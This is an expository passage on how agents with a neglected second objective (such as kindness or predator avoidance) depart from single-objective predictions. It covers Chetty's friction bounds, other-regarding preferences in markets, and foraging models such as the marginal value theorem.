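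Errors can also grow when people learn from one another. *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011) models households that are all slightly too optimistic about the economy at some times and slightly too pessimistic at others. When they are too optimistic, they buy more shares and the price rises. Other households can't tell whether the price rose because of a mistake or because somebody had good news, so they become more optimistic too, and the price rises further. Share prices end up containing less information, and everyone faces more uncertainty. Hassan and Mertens estimated that a single household would gain only 0.13 percent of its lifetime consumption by avoiding its own small errors, but 5.31 percent from living in an economy where everyone else avoided theirs.

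These results come from models, and the second figure in particular depends on assumptions such as households being unable to look for better information. The agents in all three models also depart from the optimum because of mistakes or habits, not because they have a second objective. But each agent's loss is small because the payoff is nearly flat around its maximum, and that is true whatever moves the agent away from it. A neglected objective that many people share can therefore have large effects even if each of them loses almost nothing by pursuing it.

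### Chetty's bounds

Flat optima also make it hard to work out what people want from how they react to incentives. Economists who study how taxes affect work have often found that people hardly change their hours after a tax reform, while comparisons between countries suggest larger effects. In *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, Chetty (2012) asked how much of this difference could come from *frictions*, such as the difficulty of changing jobs or a failure to notice the new tax rate.

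Chetty works with *elasticities*. If people buy 2 percent less of a good when its price rises by 1 percent, the elasticity is 2. The structural elasticity, ε, describes how people would respond without frictions, and the observed elasticity, ε̂, describes how they do respond. Chetty assumes only that people's average loss from failing to make the best choice is at most δ, expressed as a share of what they would spend on the good. He does not model the frictions themselves, since there are many kinds and each would need its own theory.

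**The range of choices.** If x* is the best quantity and x the actual one, then approximately

|log x − log x*| ≤ √(2εδ).

A small difference in logs is close to a percentage difference. The formula comes from taking the payoff loss that people tolerate and solving for how far they can be from the best quantity. With an elasticity of 1 and a δ of 1 percent, they can be about 14 percent above or below it.

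The baker's economist needed f″ to do this, but Chetty needs only the elasticity ε, because it already reflects how sharp the peak is. Someone who needs an exact dose of a medicine loses a great deal by taking any other amount, so they buy the same dose at any price. Their elasticity is zero, and their range shrinks to a single point. People who respond strongly to prices have flatter peaks and wider ranges.

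**The bound.** Now let the price change by D, measured in logs. The best quantity moves by ε·D. The actual quantity may start at one end of the range around the old best choice and finish at the opposite end of the range around the new one, so the observed change can differ from the best one by up to two half-widths, or 2√(2εδ). At the extremes, therefore,

(ε̂ − ε)² = 8εδ/D².

This is a quadratic equation in ε. Its two solutions are the lowest and highest structural elasticities that could lie behind the observed one:

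ε = ε̂ + (4δ/D²)(1 ± ρ), where ρ = √(1 + ε̂D²/(2δ)).

Suppose a study finds an elasticity of 0.2 after a 20 percent price change. If δ is 1 percent, the structural elasticity could be anywhere from barely above zero to more than 2. If the same finding came from a 40 percent change, the upper limit would be 0.85. Large price changes are more informative because they move the best quantity further without widening the ranges around it. When a study finds no response at all, the upper limit is 8δ/D², where D is the price change, so doubling the change cuts the limit to a quarter. Chetty points out that economists can therefore learn more about the structural elasticity from a few large changes than from many small ones, even if the small ones give a more precise average.

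If the observed response is above zero, the lower limit on the structural elasticity is too. People whose structural elasticity was zero could not deviate from their best choice, so they would show no response. Under these assumptions, frictions therefore cannot create the appearance of a response, although they can hide a real one.

For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take a job, the share of people who say yes can differ from the best share by only about the elasticity times δ. With an elasticity of 1 and a δ of 1 percent, that is 1 percent in either direction instead of 14 percent. With the same δ, if a study found an elasticity of 0.2 after a 20 percent change, the structural elasticity would be between about 0.18 and 0.22.

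The expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for people with low earnings, shows why the two cases differ. The government made the credit much more generous between 1993 and 1996. Chetty calculated that someone who had been undecided about taking a job paying 5,000 dollars a year now gained about 1,000 dollars a year by taking it. Someone already earning 5,000 dollars received the extra money without changing their hours, and would gain only about 50 dollars more by adjusting them to the new optimum. Inattention or the trouble of changing a schedule could easily outweigh 50 dollars a year, but is much less likely to outweigh 1,000. Most studies found that the expansion drew people into work and had almost no effect on the hours of people who already had jobs.

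The bound for yes-or-no choices fails when the price change is too small. If D is less than 2δ, the elasticity has no upper limit, because many people could be nearly indifferent without this showing in the data.

The United States cut income tax rates substantially in 1986. Chetty calculated that, with a structural elasticity of 0.5, a person with a taxable income of 100,000 dollars should have raised their earnings by 13,000 dollars. After subtracting the burden of the extra work, they would have been only about 1,000 dollars a year better off. Most people who earned less than 100,000 dollars would have lost under 1 percent of their after-tax earnings by ignoring the reform. Someone with an income of 200,000 dollars would have lost 4,500 dollars, or nearly 3 percent, and the short-run responses that researchers observed were among top earners.

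He then combined fifteen estimates of how much people with jobs change their hours or taxable income. The average observed elasticity was 0.15. If frictions cost people up to 1 percent of after-tax earnings, a single structural elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54 could explain all fifteen estimates. Frictions of 0.5 percent would be enough to reconcile them, with an elasticity of 0.33. This is his preferred estimate, and it is more than twice the observed average. For the decision whether to work at all, the observed average was 0.25, which needed little correction. Reconciling those studies would require frictions of up to 18 percent, so the groups they covered probably differ in how they respond.

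These estimates assume that everyone has the same structural elasticity for hours and that none of the studies was biased. The bounds also widen if people tolerate larger losses. With a δ of 5 percent, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.23. More generally, Chetty cautions that the bounds hold only if the underlying model is correct apart from the frictions. His model leaves out the skills people gain by working, limits on borrowing, and uncertainty about the future, and he warns that allowing for frictions does not justify using a poor model.

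### From frictions to neglected objectives

The first step of Chetty's method also works for neglected objectives, because his range of choices depends on how much people give up, whatever their reason. An economist who is confident that the baker won't sacrifice more than 1 percent of her profit can predict a price between 5.60 and 6.40 without knowing whether she is kind, lazy or misinformed. The advantages of large changes and yes-or-no choices also apply, as long as the neglected objective doesn't grow along with the incentive.

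The second step is usually too pessimistic. Chetty has to allow for people who stray from their optimum in one direction before a price change and in the other after it. Suppose the baker's cost rises from 2 dollars to 4 and she always stays within 1 percent of the highest possible profit. She might raise her price from 6.40 to 6.70, an increase of only 30 cents, or from 5.60 to 7.30, an increase of 1.70. But if she strays because of a steady concern for her customers, her price is always below the profit-maximising one. A baker with a w of about 0.18 gives up 1 percent of her profit at either cost and raises her price by 1.10. An economist who knows that one constant motive is responsible can therefore predict the increase much more closely.

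In the long run, though, neglected objectives are the more serious problem. Chetty wants to know the structural elasticity because people may eventually behave as it predicts, once they have found new jobs or learned the new tax rates. The kind baker will still charge 5.79 next year, because although she gives up 4 cents of profit, she is better off by her own standards than she would be at 6 dollars. The economist also has less reason to expect her sacrifice to stay small, since people try to avoid large losses from friction, but a baker with a w of 0.5 willingly gives up 11 percent of her profit.

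For the same reason, the economist can sometimes tell which of the two he is dealing with by watching what happens when the stakes rise. Suppose the baker charges 5.79 dollars and a new housing estate brings her ten times as many customers, with the same tastes as before. The low price now costs her 44 cents of profit instead of 4. If she kept it only because a new price list would cost her 10 cents, she will now print the list and charge 6 dollars. If she charges 5.79 for her customers' sake, she will keep that price, because the total benefit to them has also grown tenfold.

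## When do other objectives leave the prediction intact, and when do they overturn it?

The baker's concern for her customers lowers the price of her bread because the price affects them. Now suppose she shops at a large city market and cares about the strangers there as much as about her customers. An economist who ignores this concern can still predict exactly what she buys, because the strangers are equally well off whatever she chooses. The formula for the choice error multiplies w by g′, the rate at which her choice changes the neglected objective. Here g′ is zero, so the error is zero however large w is.

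### The separability theorem

Say she has 12 dollars to spend on cheese at 3 dollars a piece and apples at 1 dollar a bag, and the value to her of what she buys is c × a, where c is the number of pieces of cheese and a is the number of bags of apples. She does best by spending half her money on each, which gets her two pieces of cheese and six bags of apples. If she also cares about the strangers' well-being, s, she maximises c × a + w × s, where w is the weight she gives it. Nothing she buys changes s, so she buys the same basket whether w is 0.1 or 100.

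The prediction also requires separability, which here means that her ranking of baskets for herself never depends on what other people have or could afford. If she wants whichever cheese is in fashion, this condition fails, and the economist has to know what other people are buying before he can predict her purchases.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, proved that the selfish model needs exactly this condition. They consider competitive markets, where every buyer takes prices as given. There, a person's purchases depend only on prices and her own income if and only if her utility has the form

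V(m(x), other people's situation),

where x is her own basket, m(x) is its value to her apart from any comparison with others, and V increases with m.

The theorem doesn't require her to put a fixed weight on other people. She may pity strangers when they are poor and envy them when they are rich, as long as these feelings never change which of two baskets she would rather have. She must also always want more for herself. The theorem doesn't cover someone so uncomfortable about being rich that she leaves money unspent.

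One half of the proof is short. At given prices and income, one affordable basket has the highest m. Since V increases with m, that basket also gives her the highest V, whatever is happening to other people.

The other half of the proof assumes that a person's purchases never respond to other people's situation. Because she maximises a utility function, her purchases have certain regularities. For example, they stay the same if all prices and her income double. If they also vary smoothly with prices and income, a theorem by Hurwicz and Uzawa lets an economist recover from them a function m of her own basket that would produce the same purchases when maximised. Since her purchases don't depend on what others have, the same m ranks her baskets correctly in every situation. Two baskets with the same m therefore leave her equally satisfied in any given situation. This proves that her utility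 depends on her basket only through m.

### What purchases cannot reveal

Dufwenberg and colleagues show that if everyone in a market meets the condition, replacing each person with a selfish twin who maximises m would leave the equilibrium prices and purchases unchanged. A perfect fit between market data and the selfish model is therefore no evidence that people are selfish, or that markets have made them so. Looking at larger price changes could narrow Chetty's bounds, but it can't distinguish the generous shopper from her selfish twin, because they respond identically to a price change of any size.

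A model that assumes people are selfish may wrongly predict which changes they would welcome. Heidhues and Riedel, in *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, describe two altruists who each value a unit of the other's well-being at 0.9 of a unit of their own. If one owns everything, her utility is about 1.59 and the other's is about 1.43. If she gives the other a twentieth of her goods, their utilities rise to about 1.73 and 1.60. Both prefer the transfer, but the selfish model predicts that the owner will oppose it.

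An economist could learn that a person cares about others from gifts she makes outside the market. A lack of gifts would be weaker evidence that she doesn't care, because when many people care about the same poor family, each may leave the giving to the others.

### Where the protection ends

The theorem assumes that shoppers ignore their own effect on prices. In a large market that effect is tiny but falls on many people. Suppose shoppers buy a million loaves a day and one extra purchase raises the price by a millionth of a dollar. Buyers together then pay a dollar more. A shopper who counted every buyer's loss in full and ignored the sellers would have a reason to buy less, however large the market. If she also counted the sellers, their one-dollar gain would cancel the loss. In the formulas that Dufwenberg and colleagues take from earlier research, people mostly care about the average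 person or about average differences, so a dollar spread over a million people is negligible.

Someone with **market power**, who can set a price, has a larger effect on others. That is why the village baker with a w of 0.4 charges 5 dollars instead of 6. Competition can make the selfish prediction correct again. Suppose a second baker opens across the street with the same bread and costs, and customers always go to the cheaper shop. Either baker can win all the trade by charging a cent less than the other, so the price falls to about 2 dollars, the cost of making a loaf, whether or not the first baker is kind.

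Dufwenberg and colleagues mention a similar result by their coauthor Joel Sobel for traders who have some influence over prices. In an auction with many buyers and sellers, a buyer who withdraws out of kindness mainly makes room for another buyer. If each trader would rather trade than let someone else do so at the same price, the outcome is the competitive one, even if the traders all care about one another's gains.

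Trade between people who know each other is different because a buyer can reward or punish a particular seller. A villager whose grocer gave away food during a flood might keep buying from him even when the supermarket is cheaper, but she couldn't reward him this way in an anonymous market because she would have no way to single him out.

**Public goods** also remove the protection, since what one person contributes benefits everyone. Suppose an hour of the baker's work on the village green is worth 2 dollars to her and to each of 20 neighbours, and working z hours is as bad for her as losing z²/2 dollars. If she is selfish, she stops after two hours, when the trouble of working a little longer equals the benefit to her. If she gives her neighbours' benefit a weight w of only 0.01, she counts another 40 cents per hour and works 2.4 hours, a fifth longer. The same weight lowers the price of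 her bread by 2 cents.

Heidhues and Riedel found that an altruist always contributes more than the selfish model predicts, and a spiteful person contributes less. Pollution has a similar effect, because a person's consumption then directly affects how well others live.

They also show that **uncertainty** can overturn the prediction even when people only buy things for themselves. Suppose a shopper's neighbour owns a vineyard and will have 30,000 dollars to spend if next year is dry and 5,000 if it is wet, with equal odds of each. The shopper can use insurance to choose how much she will have in each case, as long as the two amounts add up to 20,000 dollars. If every doubling of her money is worth the same to her and she doesn't compare herself with anyone, she chooses 10,000 in each.

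Now suppose she minds being poorer than her neighbour. In a dry year, extra money makes her better off and narrows the gap between them. If narrowing the gap makes that money worth 50% more to her, she chooses 12,000 dollars for a dry year and 8,000 for a wet one. Her concern is separable once the weather is known, but not when she buys the insurance, because how well her neighbour does affects how much she values money in a dry year relative to a wet one.

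If he were going to have 30,000 dollars in either case, she would go back to 10,000 in each. Heidhues and Riedel prove a more general result. When the total amount that people own doesn't depend on chance, selfish people who dislike risk all insure themselves fully. Their comparisons with one another are therefore the same in every case, and the selfish equilibrium still holds under a fairly mild condition on how they feel about those comparisons.

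### Dividing ten dollars

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two games in which selfish players would leave one side with almost nothing. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, typically 10 dollars or its local equivalent. The responder can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A selfish responder would take any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the minimum, 5 cents. In the market game, nine buyers each make an offer to one seller, who can accept the highest offer or refuse it. The other eight buyers get nothing. Selfish buyers would outbid one another until the seller got 9.95 or 10 dollars.

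Players had ten rounds to learn each game. The markets reached the selfish prediction in all four cities after about five or six rounds, but bargaining never reached it. In the last round, the most common offer was half the money in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, 40 to 45 percent in Tokyo, and 40 percent in Jerusalem. Responders often refused low offers. Refusals were not more common in the cities where offers were lower, which suggests that people in the four cities had different ideas of a reasonable offer.

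One could suppose that the market made people selfish, but Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1999 that the same preferences can explain both results. In their model, a player's utility is

own money − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

Both averages cover all the other players. The first counts anyone poorer than the player as zero, and the second counts anyone richer as zero, so a player in the middle suffers from both kinds of difference. The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1 and no larger than α.

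A responder with an α of 1 would refuse an offer of 2 dollars. The proposer would get 8, so accepting would give her a utility of 2 − 6, or −4, while refusing would give her zero. She would accept anything above 3.33 dollars. Even a selfish proposer who expects to meet people like her will offer more than 5 cents, so the selfish model can mispredict his offer even when it describes his motives correctly. A proposer with a β above one half offers an equal split even without the threat of refusal.

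In the market game, a losing buyer gets nothing while the seller and the winner share 10 dollars. The loser is therefore behind by a total of 10 dollars whatever the price, and holding back can't make the result any fairer for her. If the price s is already above 5 dollars, winning at that price instead of losing raises her utility by

(10 − s)(1 + 2α/9 − 8β/9).

Since β is less than 1, this is positive until the price reaches 10. A stronger dislike of being behind makes her bid harder. Sympathy for the eight losers weakens her reason to win but doesn't remove it. Fehr and Schmidt concluded that in equilibrium the buyers bid the price up to 10, whatever their α and β.

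The responder in the ultimatum game can give up 2 dollars to remove a difference of 6, while no single buyer in the market can stop someone else from winning. Whether fairness shows in players' behaviour depends more on this difference in what they can do than on the presence of a market.

Fehr and Schmidt's model includes only amounts of money, but people also care about what else the proposer could have done. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), proposers chose between two ways of dividing ten points. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 percent of responders refused an offer of two points. When the alternative was to keep all ten, only 9 percent refused the same offer. An economist who estimated each responder's α from the first case would predict far too many refusals in the second.

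### Which firms survive

Competition can also protect the profit model by removing the firms it describes badly. Friedman's argument about survival owed much to Armen Alchian, who did not assume that anyone maximises profit in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that firms often can't know which decision will turn out best, but those that make losses eventually close, while others grow and attract imitators. An economist can then predict what surviving firms will look like without knowing why their owners made their decisions.

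Alchian compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an observer can predict that the travellers who keep going will be on that road, even though none of them chose it for the petrol. If somebody moves the stations, the observer can also predict which road will have travellers next.

The argument applies well to the two bakers across the street from each other. If one insists on charging 5 dollars, she loses her customers, and if she charges 1.50 out of generosity, she loses money on every loaf. But Alchian stressed that survival requires positive profits, not maximum profits. How much a baker can give away therefore depends on her rivals as well as her rent. If every bakery in a region belongs to someone who gives away a tenth of the bread, none has an advantage until a less generous baker opens one.

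Selection also acts slowly, and owners can resist it. A baker with a good pension could keep an unprofitable shop open for years. Some owners may not even want the highest profit. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a firm in which many small shareholders together own more than half the shares and one large shareholder owns the rest. The firm's profit greatly affects the large shareholder's wealth but has very little effect on anyone else's. If the small shareholders envy him enough, they may vote to lower its profit.

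Selection can favour firms that don't maximise profit. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) modelled firms that pay money out to their owners and go bankrupt if their reserves run out. A firm that maximises the expected value of those payments, with earlier payments weighted more heavily, keeps limited reserves and is certain to fail eventually. A firm that pays out less may survive forever. After a long enough time, nearly all the survivors in their model are firms that did not maximise profit in this sense. How long that takes depends on the conditions, so the result doesn't show that most real firms of a given age are cautious. But an economist has to work out which behaviour survives best before using survival to defend the profit model.

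### Incentives that change motives

In all these cases the agent's weights stay the same when the economist changes a price or a rule. In other cases the weights change too, as Mill's comparison with chemistry allowed. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known example in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but some came late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under 3 dollars, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late.

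A model in which parents weigh convenience against money predicts that a fine for late pickups will make them less frequent. When day-care centres introduced such a fine, late pickups instead rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier level. They stayed high after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Lateness hardly changed at the four centres that never had a fine.

According to one explanation, parents had felt guilty about taking advantage of the teachers' goodwill, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Suppose guilt bothers a parent as much as losing 5 dollars would. Before the fine, she comes late only when it saves her more than 5 dollars' worth of trouble. If a fine of 3 dollars added to the guilt, she would come late only when it saved her more than 8. If the fine replaces the guilt, the threshold drops to 3, and she comes late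 more often. A fine of 10 dollars would make her more punctual even if it removed her guilt.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that involves no change of motive. Parents may not have known what a centre would do about repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. If this explanation is correct, a single-objective model could be right about what parents wanted but wrong about what they believed. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness didn't fall after the fine was removed, since parents could have kept either the new attitude or the new information. A centre could help distinguish the two by announcing that it would do nothing to parents who came late. If lateness then rose as much as it did under the fine, the information alone could explain the result.

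The size of the incentive mattered in another of their experiments, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a fixed fee. Those who were paid nothing extra got about 28 right. Those paid an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23, and those paid one shekel got nearly 35. Tripling that rate made no difference. An economist who compared only the two higher rates with no extra payment would have concluded that the simple model predicted the direction of the effect correctly.

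Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments of this general kind in 2012. They found that incentives often reduced the influence of people's social motives, an effect called *crowding out*. In many cases the incentive still worked in the intended direction, but less strongly than it would on selfish people. The reverse, *crowding in*, also happened but seemed less common. It may occur when a penalty assures people that others will contribute too, which makes them more willing to contribute themselves.

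Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguished two ways an incentive can crowd out another motive. The presence of the incentive may reduce the motive by a fixed amount, as when any fine at all removes a parent's guilt, or each increase in the incentive may reduce the motive further. In the first case, an economist who treats parents as if they cared only about money and convenience can predict the effect of raising an existing fine from 3 dollars to 4, even though the same model failed when the centre introduced the fine. In the second case, the economist would misjudge the effect of the increase too.

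They also considered why this happens. An incentive can suggest something bad about the person who offers it, for example that an employer distrusts the staff. It may also make a moral decision look like a commercial one, or make people feel controlled. Over time, it can affect which motives people learn. These causes lead to different predictions. A worker who resents an employer's distrust may accept the same incentive from fellow workers, whereas someone who now sees the decision as commercial may continue to do so whoever offers the incentive.

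### Agents who respond to one another

Even if motives stay fixed, a few people with a neglected objective can change what everyone else does. Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran explained in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005) why this effect is large in some markets and small in others. It is large when actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that each agent wants to do more of something when others do more of it, so their responses reinforce the initial change. This is often true of firms that compete by setting prices, because a rival's lower price makes it worth lowering one's own. When more of an action by others makes each agent want to do less of it, the actions are *strategic substitutes*, and the effect is small because the responses offset the initial change. Firms that choose how much to produce are often in this position, since a rival's extra output leaves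 less room in the market.

Suppose a tenth of the bakers in a large town are kind and charge 1 dollar less than the profit model predicts. If the other bakers ignore them, the average price falls by 10 cents. More generally, let b be the amount by which each of the others lowers her price when the average falls by a dollar. With a share q of kind bakers, the average falls by

q/(1 − (1 − q)b) dollars.

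If b is 0.9, the average price falls by about 53 cents. If b is −0.9, so that the other bakers raise their prices in response, it falls by less than 6 cents. The same few kind bakers have almost ten times as much effect in the first town as in the second.

In the reinforcing case, the selfish bakers each cut their prices by about 47 cents. An economist who assumed that everyone in town was selfish would be wrong about what these bakers charge, even though he is right about what they want. In the offsetting case, they charge about 5 cents more than he predicted, and his error about the average price is smaller than if they had not reacted.

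Fehr and Tyran mainly studied people who make mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to people with other objectives. In one of their experiments, players set prices, and partway through the experimenters changed the amount of money, which lowered all the equilibrium prices. When players earned more by staying close to the others' prices, average prices took many rounds to reach the new level, because even players who understood the change had reason to wait for those who had not. Prices adjusted almost at once when players earned more by moving in the opposite direction from the others.

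The rules can also determine which minority has the larger effect. In experiments where a group shares the return on its members' contributions, many people give if others do, so a few who give nothing can lead the rest to stop. Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) found that contributions rose when members could pay to reduce the earnings of those who had given little. Fehr and Schmidt's model accounts for both results with one mix of selfish and fair-minded people. The fair-minded stop giving when they can't punish, because they don't want to earn less than those who give nothing. When punishment is allowed, a few people angry enough to use it can make contributing profitable for selfish members.

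## What do foraging animals show about a second objective?

Biologists who study foraging, the search for food, usually start by assuming that an animal has a single objective, which is to maximise its rate of energy gain (the energy it eats minus the energy it spends, per unit of time). Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but biologists can rarely count the offspring that each way of feeding produces, so they measure energy instead. Illius, in *Evolution of the control of food intake*, calls energy a convenient proxy.

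The main objective this leaves out is avoiding predators. Lima and Dill (1990), in *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, describe growing evidence that animals can assess the risk of being eaten and change it through their behavior. Foraging is an unusually good test of single-objective models because an experimenter can vary this risk, which isn't possible with a motive like a baker's kindness. For example, the experimenter can put a predator beside one of two feeders, weigh the food and time how long each animal stays.

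### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes. An animal finds food more slowly as it empties a patch, but moving to another takes time. In 1976 Eric Charnov showed that an animal that maximises its rate of energy gain should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole habitat, counting travel time. This result is called the *marginal value theorem*.

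Suppose that a bird gets 10t/(t + 2) units of energy from t minutes in a bush. That is 5 units in the first two minutes but only 1.67 in the next two. The next bush is just like this one and takes 8 minutes to reach. A round of flying and feeding lasts t + 8 minutes, so the bird's average rate is

10t/((t + 2)(t + 8)).

The bird's current rate in the bush is the slope of its gain, 20/(t + 2)². After one minute, this rate is 2.2 units a minute. If the bird always left after one minute, it would average 0.37 units a minute, so it should stay. At four minutes the two rates are equal, at about 0.56. The bird would gain less than this average in any later minute, so it does best to leave.

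Suppose a cat waits under the bushes, and each minute there is as bad for the bird as losing 0.1 units of energy. This subtracts 0.1t from the bird's gain in each round, and its best stay falls to 3.67 minutes. If instead a hawk hunts between the bushes, and each minute of flight is as bad as losing 0.1 units, this subtracts 0.8 from each round. The best stay rises to 4.39 minutes, because longer stays mean fewer flights. If both the cat and the hawk are present, every minute is as bad as losing 0.1 units wherever the bird spends it, and the best stay is four minutes again.

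The baker's kindness could only lower her price, but a biologist who ignores danger may predict a stay that is too long, too short or exactly right. To tell which, the biologist needs to know where the danger is, not just how much the bird minds it.

The bird gives up very little food in any of these cases. Its rate of energy gain is less than 0.2 percent below the maximum if it stays 3.67 or 4.39 minutes, and at most 1 percent below for any stay between about 3.3 and 4.9 minutes. A weak second objective, or a little carelessness, can therefore noticeably change how long the bird stays, just as either could change the baker's price.

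### Animals usually stay too long

Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, compared the theorem's exact predictions of when animals leave a food patch with the results of 26 studies. The animals missed the predicted time in 23 of them. They mostly stayed too long in 19, mostly left too early in two, and did both about equally in the other two. Carelessness should make animals leave too early about as often as too late. In seven more studies, the theorem's exact predictions could not all be right, but Nonacs couldn't tell whether the animals had stayed too long or left too early.

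The error varied widely. Bluegill sunfish stayed on average 4 to 157 percent longer than predicted, while in one experiment 11 of 12 starlings stayed for the predicted time. Male dung flies, for which the "patch" is a female and the stay is a mating, left 14 percent earlier than predicted.

Of the 21 studies that found errors mainly in one direction, 19 found animals staying longer than the theorem predicted. If both directions were equally likely, 19 or more studies would find this only about once in 9,000 times. That figure treats the studies as independent, although several used the same species, and Nonacs did not check their calculations. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something that regularly makes animals stay longer.

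In one experiment, blue jays stayed too long in empty patches, and even longer if the experimenters had fed them beforehand. Feeding should not have made the jays more pessimistic about finding food, so the result counts against the idea that animals stay too long because they underestimate how much food there is elsewhere.

Nonacs proposed that the missing factors were danger and the animal's condition, and he explored them with a simulation. Each patch had 20 hiding places and contained 12, 8 or 4 prey. The animal searched one hiding place at a time and used energy whether or not it found anything. It died if its reserves ran out or a predator caught it. In the standard version, a predator might be waiting in any patch, but the longer the animal had been there without meeting one, the safer the patch was likely to be. Moving to another patch carried a 5 percent risk of death.

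Nonacs calculated whether an animal should stay in a patch or leave for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and time in the patch. He then compared 20,000 simulated animals that made these decisions with others that followed the marginal value theorem. When the goal was to survive, and neither staying nor moving affected the danger, animals following the theorem did 98 percent as well as the others. In the standard version of the model, they did only 21 percent as well. The figure was 78 percent for parents gathering food for their young and 45 percent for animals also looking for mates.

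The best decisions consistently kept animals in patches longer than the theorem predicts. The reason is much the same as for the bird and the hawk. A patch where nothing has attacked for a while is safer than the next one, so most of the danger comes from moving. An animal with large reserves could stay in a safe but nearly empty patch, while a hungry one behaved more as the theorem predicts.

If animals could not reduce the danger by staying in a patch, the level of danger hardly affected when they left. They could still avoid danger by not foraging. In one version of the simulation, Nonacs gave such animals a refuge with no food and no predators. They spent nearly half their time there, and this hardly changed when he cut the danger in the patches to a fifth. A biologist who timed only their patch visits could find that the theorem worked well and miss the time they spent hiding. Nonacs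 suggests that desert rodents might respond this way to owls, but avoid rattlesnakes, which lie in wait, by moving between patches less often.

The simulation shows only that danger and the animals' condition could have produced the errors. Most of the studies did not describe these factors explicitly, so Nonacs couldn't check whether the errors were largest where his model predicts. Many of the animals were also in laboratories, where no predator could reach them, so his explanation covers those cases only if the animals still behaved as though one could.

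### What the simple model gets right

Exact predictions did even worse in an earlier survey. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that he and John Krebs found only 11 clear quantitative successes in 125 studies, although about 64 percent of the studies were not designed to test exact predictions. The survey covered the marginal value theorem and a similar model of diet.

The diet model ranks prey by how much energy they provide per minute of handling, which includes eating them. Suppose a beetle gives a bird 10 units of energy, a fly gives it 4, and each takes two minutes to handle. If the bird finds a beetle after every two minutes of searching, eating only beetles provides 10 units every four minutes, or 2.5 a minute. A fly provides only 2 units per minute of handling, so the bird should ignore flies, however common they are. If a beetle takes eight minutes to find, eating only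 beetles provides just 1 unit a minute, and the bird should eat every fly it meets.

Animals tend to prefer the more profitable prey. Even a critic of foraging models found support for this in over 75 percent of the relevant studies. But animals often eat only some of a type of prey that the models predict they should always accept or always ignore. Results are mixed on whether the abundance of a less profitable prey matters. The most reliable result about patches is that animals stay longer in one when the next is farther away. Stephens knew of only two studies that found otherwise, and he thought this might be the most general finding in the field.

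He argued that successful predictions are the ones that still hold when the model changes. In the bird and cat example, if the flight between bushes takes 18 minutes instead of 8, the single-objective model predicts that the bird's stay will rise from 4 minutes to 6. With the cat under the bushes, the bird's best stay rises from 3.67 minutes to 5.17. The model overestimates both stays and overestimates the increase by a third, but it correctly predicts a longer stay. The all-or-nothing rule is much more fragile, because a model that allows for slight variation in an animal's choices no longer predicts it.

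The marginal value theorem can get even the direction of an effect wrong. When Nonacs made travel use more energy in his simulation, animals that were trying to survive or find mates left slightly more food behind in the richest patches, whereas the theorem predicts that they would leave less.

Besides predators, the energy model omits how variable the food supply is. In an experiment that Stephens describes, yellow-eyed juncos chose between a steady supply of food and a variable one with the same average. An animal that maximises its long-term average would be indifferent. The juncos preferred the steady supply when they were getting enough food to maintain their weight, and the variable one when they were not. They may have been minimising the chance of falling short of what they needed. If the average amount is too little to survive on, a variable supply at least offers a chance of getting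 enough. Results like this led Stephens to give up the strict claim that animals maximise their rate of gain, but he kept the milder claim that they tend to choose options that provide more food in less time.

### How much food is safety worth?

To correct the energy model, a biologist needs to know how much danger counts against food. Brown (1988), in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, worked this out from the food that animals leave behind. A forager that makes the best choice should stop when its harvest rate, H, only just covers the costs of continuing:

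H = C + P + MOC.

Here C is the energy the animal uses to forage, P is the danger expressed as an amount of food, and MOC, the missed opportunity cost, is the value of what the animal could be doing instead. The bird with the cat follows this rule, with C set to zero. When it leaves at 3.67 minutes, it is still harvesting about 0.62 units a minute. It could average 0.52 by moving on, after allowing for the danger in later bushes (MOC), and the remaining 0.10 is the danger of staying (P).

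Brown tested his method on four species of desert rodent in Arizona. He put out trays containing 3 grams of millet seed mixed into 3 litres of sifted soil. After a night or a day of foraging, he measured the remaining seeds and identified the visitors from their footprints. The rodents consistently left different amounts in trays under bushes than in trays in the open.

Suppose a rodent finds a tenth of the remaining seeds each minute. One night it left 0.6 grams in a tray under a bush and 1 gram in a tray in the open, so when it stopped it was harvesting 0.06 grams a minute under the bush and 0.10 in the open. If it used energy at the same rate and had the same alternatives at both trays, it needed an extra 0.04 grams a minute to make up for the added danger in the open. That figure depends on both how much more dangerous the open is and how much weight the rodent gives to danger. To find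 the weight, a biologist would also need to know how much more often rodents die in the open.

Brown (1999) pointed out that leftover food also reflects vigilance. A rodent that keeps looking up for owls finds fewer seeds per minute in the same tray. If the rodent found only 8 percent of the remaining seeds per minute in the open, it was harvesting 0.08 grams a minute when it stopped. The extra danger then accounts for a difference of 0.02 grams a minute, half the first estimate.

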